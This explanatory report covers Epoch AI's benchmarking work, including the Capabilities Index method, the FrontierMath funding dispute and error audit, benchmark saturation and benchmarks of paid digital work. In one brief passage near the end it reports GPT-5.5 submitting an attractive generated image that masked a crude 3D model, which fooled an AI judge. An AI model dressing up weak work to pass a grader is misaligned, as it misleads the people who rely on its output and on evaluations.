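# Epoch AI on benchmark saturation and measuring AI's economic impact

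## Pooling benchmark scores: the Benchmarking Hub and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence and estimates how fast it is advancing, what drives its progress and what it means for the economy. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled records on hundreds of machine learning models. They turned the project into an organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model). *Making sense of AI* describes Epoch AI's purpose as helping people understand AI "from a neutral perspective". Its staff disagree about whether advances in AI will be good for the world, and the signed essays in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, express their writers' own views.

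Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donors. The dominant one listed in its *Funders* page is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose grants since June 2022 total about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also takes commissioned work from companies whose models it ranks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. These financial ties make it more important that outsiders can check the scores, though they don't show that any score is wrong.

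A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. It is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years, so a single benchmark can't track progress for long. GPT-4, released in March 2023, already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, so even a far better model could gain at most 8 points. On a harder test, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 1%. GPT-5 scored 87% on that test in August 2025, but the test could not have been used to distinguish GPT-4 from the weaker models of its day, because nearly all of them scored close to zero.

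### The Benchmarking Hub

Epoch launched its public database of scores, the Benchmarking Hub, on 27 November 2024. Epoch AI (2024) presented it as an independent alternative to AI companies' claims about their own models. The first release covered two tests that Epoch ran itself, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest problems in a collection of high-school competition mathematics.

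Independent runs can differ considerably from developers' figures. Anthropic announced a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in how it and Anthropic set up the test, which evaluators often don't report.

In February 2025 Epoch rebuilt its benchmarking system on Inspect, the UK government's open-source evaluation software. As Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) explains, the hub now keeps the prompt, the model's answer and the score for every question, which readers can see in a log viewer. These records can help explain odd scores. For example, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often failed to put its answers in the required format.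 However, copyright discussions have kept the MATH Level 5 logs offline, and outsiders can read model outputs on only ten public questions from FrontierMath, Epoch's set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems.

The hub supplies scores for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's single scale of general capability. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks behind the current index. Epoch runs 13 of these itself, counting old and new versions of FrontierMath separately, and takes 32 from external leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as GSM8K and the general-knowledge exam MMLU, it uses scores that developers reported. Epoch can audit imported scores much less closely than its own, and developers can pick results that make their models look better. Epoch relies on its own runs and the independent leaderboards to dilute that bias.

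### How the index is built

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the index itself is an independent Epoch product.

The method borrows from item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and test difficulty together, so that an examiner can compare students who sat different papers. For each model and benchmark, the expected score is

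score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model scores above that and a less capable one below it, along an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0% and 100%. The slope sets how quickly the curve rises. Rearranging the formula gives

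ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

so each extra point of capability adds a constant amount, α, to the logarithm of the odds of success. In that sense the scale is linear, although the benchmark scores themselves are not.

Epoch knows none of the three quantities in advance, so it looks for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce a sparse grid of scores. Models that took more than one test make it possible to compare models that took different ones, and the fit combines many such links. In an earlier release of Epoch's data, for instance, Google's small model Gemma 7B scored 46% on GSM8K and GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock AIME, but neither had a score on the other's test. GPT-4o mini took both, scoring 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock AIME. Those two results imply that the mock AIME is much harder, and so GPT-5's 87% reflects far more capability than Gemma's 46%.

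The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch therefore fixes two points on the scale, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with chess ratings, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, adjusts for known errors in a benchmark's answers, and takes each model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of thinking time.

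The original version used least squares to choose the single set of values that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. In 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch replaced this with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every quantity, each weighted by how well it accounts for the scores. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that they switched to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that the noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%.

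Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the published score as the average of a model's range, with a 90% interval running from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% chance that the AI model's capability, relative to the two anchors, lies inside that interval. Using the same method to compare models directly, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved scores by only about one point on average. The intervals do not account for the possibility that the S-curve is the wrong shape or that Epoch's set of tests is unrepresentative.

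The table below illustrates the effect of slope using two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. The first three rows are Epoch's, and the last two are calculated here from its rounded slopes.

| ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
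|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 169 | 99.3% | 86.9% |
| 174 | 99.8% | 90.8% |

A rise in ECI from 145 to 150 corresponds to a gain of 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 10 on WeirdML. A rise from 169 to 174, the two highest scores Epoch had published by early November 2026, corresponds to a gain of just under half a percentage point on ARC-AGI and about four on WeirdML. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models sharply for a short while and then stops distinguishing them, while a shallower one like WeirdML stays useful longer but never separates models as well as ARC-AGI does at first.

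### What the index has found

The current index covers 264 models released since the start of 2023. Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best available score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Both rates come from straight lines fitted to the models that set a record on release, 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning ones.

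Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. The September trend line had projected about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the central forecast but still within the interval, at its upper edge, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

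A long series of comparable scores also makes it possible to estimate algorithmic progress, meaning the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues, whose dataset held 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, assumed that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

C = k log F + b

Here F is compute, k is the return to scaling it up, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To isolate k, the paper compares models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since models in a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168 on the paper's own scale, which uses much smaller units than the ECI. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

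The central figure is not robust. LLaMA 3.1 alone implies a factor of 20 and LLaMA 2 a factor of 4, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. The authors could not explain the outlying LLaMA 3.1 result. Three model families from one company are weak evidence for a claim about the whole field, and the calculation also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

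They also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration, such as might follow if AI began to automate AI research. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration. In the real data, it found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold of two. Epoch's later figures of 6 and 14 points a year imply a bigger jump, but that analysis sorted models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups beforehand instead of estimating the date of the break from the data. Because false alarms are so common, the index can give reason to investigate whether progress has sped up, but confirming it requires other evidence.

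### Whether one number is enough

The formula gives each model a single capability score, which assumes that coding, mathematics and vision improve together, as they largely do. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern in which Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

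Greg Burnham, now Epoch's head of benchmarks, had already named the pattern in a 2025 essay. He ran a principal components analysis, which finds the few underlying dimensions that explain most of the variation in a table of scores. The first dimension resembled general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

By 2026 the difference was large enough to reverse rankings. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the version that uses only software engineering benchmarks. The general score would have misled someone choosing a model for programming, which is one reason Epoch publishes the separate indices.

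A more thorough remedy is to estimate several abilities at once. Researchers outside Epoch did this in the summer of 2026 with four axes: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and old-style question answering. They wanted to place people on the same scale as models, which a single axis cannot do because most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy and GPQA nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different axes unless the researchers added extra assumptions. Even with those assumptions, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently. A single number therefore leaves out real differences between models, but the available data can barely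 support a more detailed measure.

A separate doubt concerns the distances between scores, on which every statement about the pace of progress depends. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a similar capability scale from benchmark results and used it to track the price of AI services at constant quality. When Zhu removed the benchmarks suspected of contamination (the leakage of test questions into training data), the ranking of models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 between the two versions. But the price index, which fell by 0.73 log points a year (roughly a halving) in Zhu's main estimate, shifted by 0.49. The distances on a scale can therefore change even when the ranking is stable. Zhu's result concerns prices and does not show that Epoch's trend of 14 points a year is wrong, but that trend also depends on the distances between scores.

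Scores also change when Epoch refits its statistical model, which estimates everything jointly, so new results for one AI model can shift the scores of others. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 by 11 November, a change of more than half the gap between Astra and the new record. The choice of tests also affects scores. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would double its weight, because the method uses overall scores, not answers to individual questions.

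### When few benchmarks still discriminate

The index can still measure progress after any single benchmark saturates, but it needs some benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. In the formula, that band is about 4.4/α points wide, or 21 ECI points for ARC-AGI and 55 for WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the best models would cross the first band in eighteen months and the second in just under four years, broadly in line with Epoch's estimate of how long benchmarks last. The widths are again calculated here from the rounded slopes, as are the upper ends of the bands, which are at an ECI of about 156 for ARC-AGI and 173 for WeirdML. Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 is above both.

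So far Epoch has kept up with stronger models by adding harder benchmarks. The index had 39 benchmarks in an early release and now has 59. Fable 5.2 has a score, so it must have had middling results on at least four of them. If there were too few hard benchmarks, a stronger model could do too well to qualify for a score.

Problems would appear before that point. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly every model tested on them had scored close to zero, where the curve is flat. If a new model does well on such a test while scoring near 100% on everything else, it is hard to tell from the data whether the model is very capable or the test was easier than it had seemed. The estimates therefore have the least support at the top of the scale, which attracts the most attention.

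Perfect scores cause a related problem. The Bayesian version cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch records it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. Under the formula, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, taken alone, implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% implies 44. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but less so as more of them approach 100%.

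The obvious candidate for an outside check on the index is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this measure. Epoch has since made METR's time horizons one of the index's 59 inputs, so agreement between the two is now weaker confirmation. METR faces the same shortage of hard tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

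Benchmarks are limited by their quality as well as their difficulty. Epoch began auditing benchmarks in 2026, and Stewart (2026) announced the initiative in *The Epoch Brief* in early October. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported more reviews there. Epoch rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to reach a verdict on another four.

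## FrontierMath: who paid for it, its errors and its saturation

The Epoch Capabilities Index needs a steady supply of hard tests, and FrontierMath is Epoch's best-known attempt to build such a test. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it. Almost all the problems are unpublished, to keep AI developers from training on them, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check.

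Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as running from undergraduate problems to ones that suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The original set had 350 problems. Epoch completed the 300 in Tiers 1–3 in February 2025 and added the 50 in Tier 4 in the middle of that year. It published twelve of the problems as samples and scores models on the rest.

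According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run Python code, within a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It must then submit a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. Nobody has to read the model's reasoning, which keeps testing cheap but means the score can't show whether the model could have proved its answer.

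When Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved about 25%.

### The funding dispute

On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch revised its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Epoch had never told the mathematicians who was paying. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed strict rules to keep the problems secret, and most people assumed that only Epoch would hold the answers.

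Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the funder or OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI lab was funding the work, and it had not named the lab. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and said its agreement not to train models on them was only verbal.

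Epoch later published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems and owns them. It has the solutions to all but 50. Those 50 are a holdout set, whose solutions Epoch keeps from AI developers so that it can check scores independently. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

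The statement also changed the explanation for the secrecy, which Besiroglu had blamed on the contract. According to the statement, Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible, since Besiroglu had already said that some contributors knew a lab was involved. But the contract explains only why contributors did not learn OpenAI's name, not why many of them were unaware that any AI company was paying.

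The arrangement cast doubt on o3's score, because OpenAI had run the test itself while holding most of the answers. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Several commenters on LessWrong worried more about repeated testing than about training, because a developer that can run a hard test whenever it likes can use the results to choose between designs, an advantage its rivals lack. Some contributors may also have thought they were helping to warn the public of dangerous capabilities, and might have refused to help a company develop them.

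A holdout set can address only part of this. A model that has memorised solutions should do better on the problems its developer has than on the ones Epoch held back, but 50 problems make a weak check. If a model can really solve 25% of the problems, its scores on the 250 accessible problems and the 50 others could differ by about 13 percentage points by chance alone (a 95% range, calculated here). OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems, so it could in principle work out the answers, although Besiroglu and Glazer had at first said that OpenAI would not see the set. The check also would not reveal whether OpenAI had used the test to choose between designs, because a better design would raise both scores. Epoch was still finishing the set when the dispute broke out, so it could not have used it to check the December announcement.

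Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. OpenAI had announced a different version in December, and the two tests used different sets of problems and possibly allowed different amounts of computation. The lower score is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, but it does mean the December figure was a poor guide to the product customers received.

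### The 2026 audit

In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. After people had checked the flagged problems, Epoch released version 2 of the benchmark on 12 June.

| | Original | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

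Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Earlier estimates of the error rate were 7% to 10%, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. Keeping the problems secret to protect them from AI developers had also prevented outside mathematicians from finding the mistakes.

Errors of this kind usually lower scores, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. If all 147 errors had that effect, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the original test. Bogaart and colleagues report that all models scored higher on version 2, while the rankings stayed similar. The original test therefore ranked the models reasonably well but understated how close they all were to a perfect score.

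Secrecy has also hampered Benchmark Reviews, Epoch's audits of other people's tests. The most common obstacle so far has been that outsiders can't see enough of a test to assess it, which left half of the first eight reviews without a verdict. Epoch also builds benchmarks that compete for attention with the ones it reviews, and its record with FrontierMath is a good reason for someone else to review Epoch's own benchmarks.

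### From 2% to 98%

Scores on Tier 4 rose very quickly in 2026. Early in the year, Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website, and it solved 15 of the 48 private problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. By June, two models had reached 75% or more on the corrected version, The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI announced a score of about 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

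| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 1 | Epoch |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 2 | Epoch |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2 | Epoch |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 | OpenAI |

Some of the rise between early 2026 and June came from the corrections, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. Version 2 has 41 private Tier 4 problems. Fable 5's score corresponds to 36 of them and Astra's 97.6% to 40, so the next model can improve on Astra by at most one problem.

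The highest score again comes from the company that owns the original problems and has exclusive access to some of them. The case for saturation doesn't depend on that score, because Epoch itself tested Fable 5, whose maker, Anthropic, has no such access. The ECI can still compare the top models by using harder tests, but FrontierMath now adds little to that comparison.

### Are benchmarks doomed?

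Before Epoch AI released its coding benchmark MirrorCode in June 2026, Anson Ho put this question to two colleagues on Epoch's podcast. He set out the pessimist's case: most tests saturate within months, a hard one can cost millions of dollars, and a team that spends half a year building one may find that the latest models can already solve it.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, thinks this is closer to a golden age for benchmarks. He argued that they may answer a smaller share of people's questions about AI but provide more information in total, because models can do so much more. Even a test that models solve on the day it comes out is useful, since it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He also pointed out that earlier jumps in ability, around GPT-4 and again with the first reasoning models, saturated many tests, but benchmarking continued. GPQA Diamond,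 a set of PhD-level science questions, took about two years to saturate. To avoid wasting effort on a new benchmark, he would first test models on a few of the hardest tasks and drop the project if the models solved them.

He suggested measuring spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led work on MirrorCode, agreed that the benefits might grow as fast as the costs, because knowing what AI can do matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

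FrontierMath partly supports Burnham. A score of 98% is good evidence that a model can solve very hard, self-contained problems with checkable answers, but it is little use for comparing that model with its successor. For 19 months, errors in the benchmark also made the scores understate what models could do. The argument that budgets have to grow with AI companies' revenue has a weakness too, because those companies are the most likely source of the money, and Epoch has already had one damaging dispute over such funding.

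Adamczewski was more cautious about what a high score means. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy and society than those that followed. Burnham answered that people should conclude only that a model can do tasks similar to those in the test. Adamczewski replied that it is very hard to say what counts as similar. Burnham thinks past results misled people mostly because readers expected too much, whereas Adamczewski suspects that long, messy, real-world work may be inherently difficult to turn into a test.

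Researchers outside Epoch share some of the pessimism. Researchers at METR warned in November 2026 that skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests at the frontier. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

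### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch expanded to 50 problems in July 2026, makes a harder test by using mathematics questions without known answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that each solution is hard to find but easy to check, so a computer program called a verifier can recognise it. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had failed to find one, but a computer can check a candidate almost at once.

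Developers cannot train models on the answers to open problems until someone finds them, and a solution is useful in itself. But the method leaves out most of mathematics, including questions whose answers are long proofs. Epoch also guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution, so nobody knows the highest possible score. According to the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* open-problems page, Epoch removed two problems in July because their verifiers could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

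AI has solved several of the problems. The first was a 2019 conjecture by the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson, from the lowest of the benchmark's four grades of importance. In August Epoch provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people had found with Claude. That same month it credited humans with another problem, on the symmetries of polynomial equations, because the people who solved it could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. By September such cases were common enough that Epoch added a third label, "human + AI". Judging a model's own ability from a solved problem is therefore getting harder.

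OpenAI is also the only company to have bought access to the verifiers, though this time Epoch owns the benchmark and has disclosed the sale. OpenAI can again test its models as often as it likes, but that matters less than it did for the original FrontierMath, because a new solution is a real discovery however many attempts it took.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a second collection with stricter rules, made up of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the four other models solved none. Further attempts under looser rules brought Astra's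 total to five. All its attempts, including the benchmark run, cost more than $220,000.

Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 but 3% here, so this test leaves plenty of room for improvement. But four of the five models scored zero, so it can't separate those four, just as a saturated test can't separate the best models. Some of the failures may also reflect the work required to write proofs in Lean. When researchers translated an 18-page AI proof of an Erdős problem into Lean, it ran to 1.2 million lines of code because Lean's library lacked a major theorem the proof relied on.

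Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had already been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch will have to compare those models on the remaining problems.

### Tasks that can grow

Adamczewski chooses a kind of task whose size can increase almost without limit. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR using a METR grant, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a copy that it can run but not open. To pass, the new program must exactly match the original's output on every test, including the third or so that the model never sees. The 25 programs range from small utilities to programming-language interpreters, and Adamczewski suggests that future versions could go up to projects with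 tens of millions of lines of code.

In one example from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The best AI versions still failed one of gotree's 2,001 tests, so they don't count as full solutions. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks overall, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. None of the models tested could complete the largest programs. One attempt at a large task took 19 days and cost $2,600.

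Adamczewski intended MirrorCode to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before it was finished. Epoch's current leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, with a different budget, so its scores are not comparable with the original results. Adding larger programs can keep the test difficult, but each such change interrupts the record of progress.

MirrorCode's tasks are also better defined than most software projects, because the original program defines everything the new one should do. Because the programs are mostly open-source, models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and had failed on some they apparently had memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, although Epoch can't rule out that it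 helped.

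## Tests and observation of real work

Benchmark scores have risen much faster than AI's measured effects on the economy. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons for this "productivity paradox". Benchmark designers often aim to compare new models with older ones rather than with people. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, AI developers sometimes train models for particular tests.

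An earlier Epoch essay, *The real reason AI benchmarks haven’t reflected economic impacts*, adds that researchers may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2016, people working on language models generally did not think the models could do economically useful work, so they may have deliberately made benchmarks simple and fairly cheap. If so, the gap between benchmark results and economic impact comes partly from old test design, and tests built from real work should narrow it.

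In the 2025 Epoch AI essay *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, Anson Ho asks why people still do so many tasks that take an hour or even ten minutes when models' time horizons suggest AI could do them. Ho answers that time-horizon estimates apply only to the kind of work they come from and depend heavily on how reliable the model has to be. Real tasks also come in bundles that are hard to separate. Choosing more realistic tasks won't fully solve the bundling problem, because a benchmark has to separate a task from its surroundings to grade it.

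Epoch's researchers disagree about how large the gap is between benchmark scores and practical benefits. In Epoch's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Adamczewski said that high scores had brought smaller benefits than he expected. Burnham replied that AI has already had a large impact, since its progress has attracted enormous investment and growing revenue. He said that even if AI had stopped improving at the level of GPT-4, businesses would have spent years finding uses for software that handles ordinary language.

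Burnham counts investment and sales, while Adamczewski looks at productivity statistics, so they are partly talking about different effects. Investment depends on what people expect AI to be worth, so it can far exceed what AI has added to output.

### Three benchmarks of paid work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three benchmarks meant to test models on paid digital work outside programming. They are OpenAI's GDPval; the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI; and APEX-Agents, from Mercor, which also supplies data to AI developers.

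| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Type of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video and other multimedia | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Real freelance projects | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
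| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | Experts compare AI and human work | AI checks answers against a rubric |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The Remote Labor Index has the most realistic tasks, because freelancers had already done them for clients on Upwork, at an average price of $600. In one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. But the index includes only projects that a grader can judge by looking or listening, so multimedia work dominates.

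OpenAI designed GDPval to cover a broad range of work. It started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote using a price spreadsheet and international health standards found on the web. More than half of the tasks require similar web research, which makes the test less stable over time. About 5% require forecasts or analyses of periods that have since passed, so a model can now look up what happened.

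Mercor's experts also wrote their tasks from scratch, then used AI to help make them harder, which may have made them less typical of real work. But APEX-Agents requires models to search through folders full of irrelevant files, while the other two benchmarks supply only the necessary material.

The scores are not directly comparable. Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the human professional's in 60% of GDPval comparisons and called 14% a tie, which gives the 74% in the table. The Remote Labor Index also counts work that is at least as good as the professional's, but APEX-Agents checks for specific facts instead of comparing the work with a person's.

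How long these tasks take people is a poor guide to how hard they are for AI. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet its top score was well below GDPval's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, found that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. This supports Ho's point that a time horizon measured on one kind of work may not apply to another.

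Scores have risen quickly since February. The best score on the Remote Labor Index is now Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, compared with 2.5% when the benchmark came out less than a year earlier. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports APEX-Agents scores as of June of 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 45.0% for Fable 5, each with a margin of error of about four points. The 74% score on GDPval is a poor guide to current models because it is from GPT-5.2 Pro, and later models have far outscored GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath.

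Better testing conditions probably account for part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham had warned that the index's first evaluations may have understated what models could do, because they had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours and provides more than 30 professional applications. It also has a second AI agent criticise the work until that agent is satisfied or the budget runs out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

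The Center for AI Safety still relies on human graders because its attempt to replace them with an AI judge failed. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human one. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% for human graders. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. Brand and Burnham consider AI grading reasonable for APEX-Agents, where the rubric consists of fairly objective facts.

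### What a high score would mean

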